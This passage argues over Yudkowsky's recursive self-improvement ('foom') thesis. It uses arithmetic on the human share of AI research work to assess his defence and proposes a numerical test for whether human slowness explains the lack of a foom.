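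Yudkowsky's defence is that his argument was about an AI that does the work of improving itself, whereas people still do much of that work and so set the pace. The arithmetic partly supports him. With 74% of the work still going at human speed, even an AI that did the rest instantly could speed up research by only about a third, so the absence of a foom in 2026 is weak evidence against one later.

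The objection is that this makes his claim hard to test. People will probably keep some role in AI research for a long time, if only to choose its goals and approve its spending. Supporters of the claim could cite that role, however small, as the reason whenever progress failed to explode. If the claim holds only once people have no role at all, the decisive test would come too late to serve as a warning.

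The defence would be easier to test if it included numbers. If people's slowness holds progress back, research should speed up sharply as their share of the work shrinks. Suppose AI did 90% of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and research was still less than twice as fast. The remaining human work could not explain this unless it took much longer than before. Otherwise, diminishing returns or a shortage of computing power for experiments would be a better explanation.
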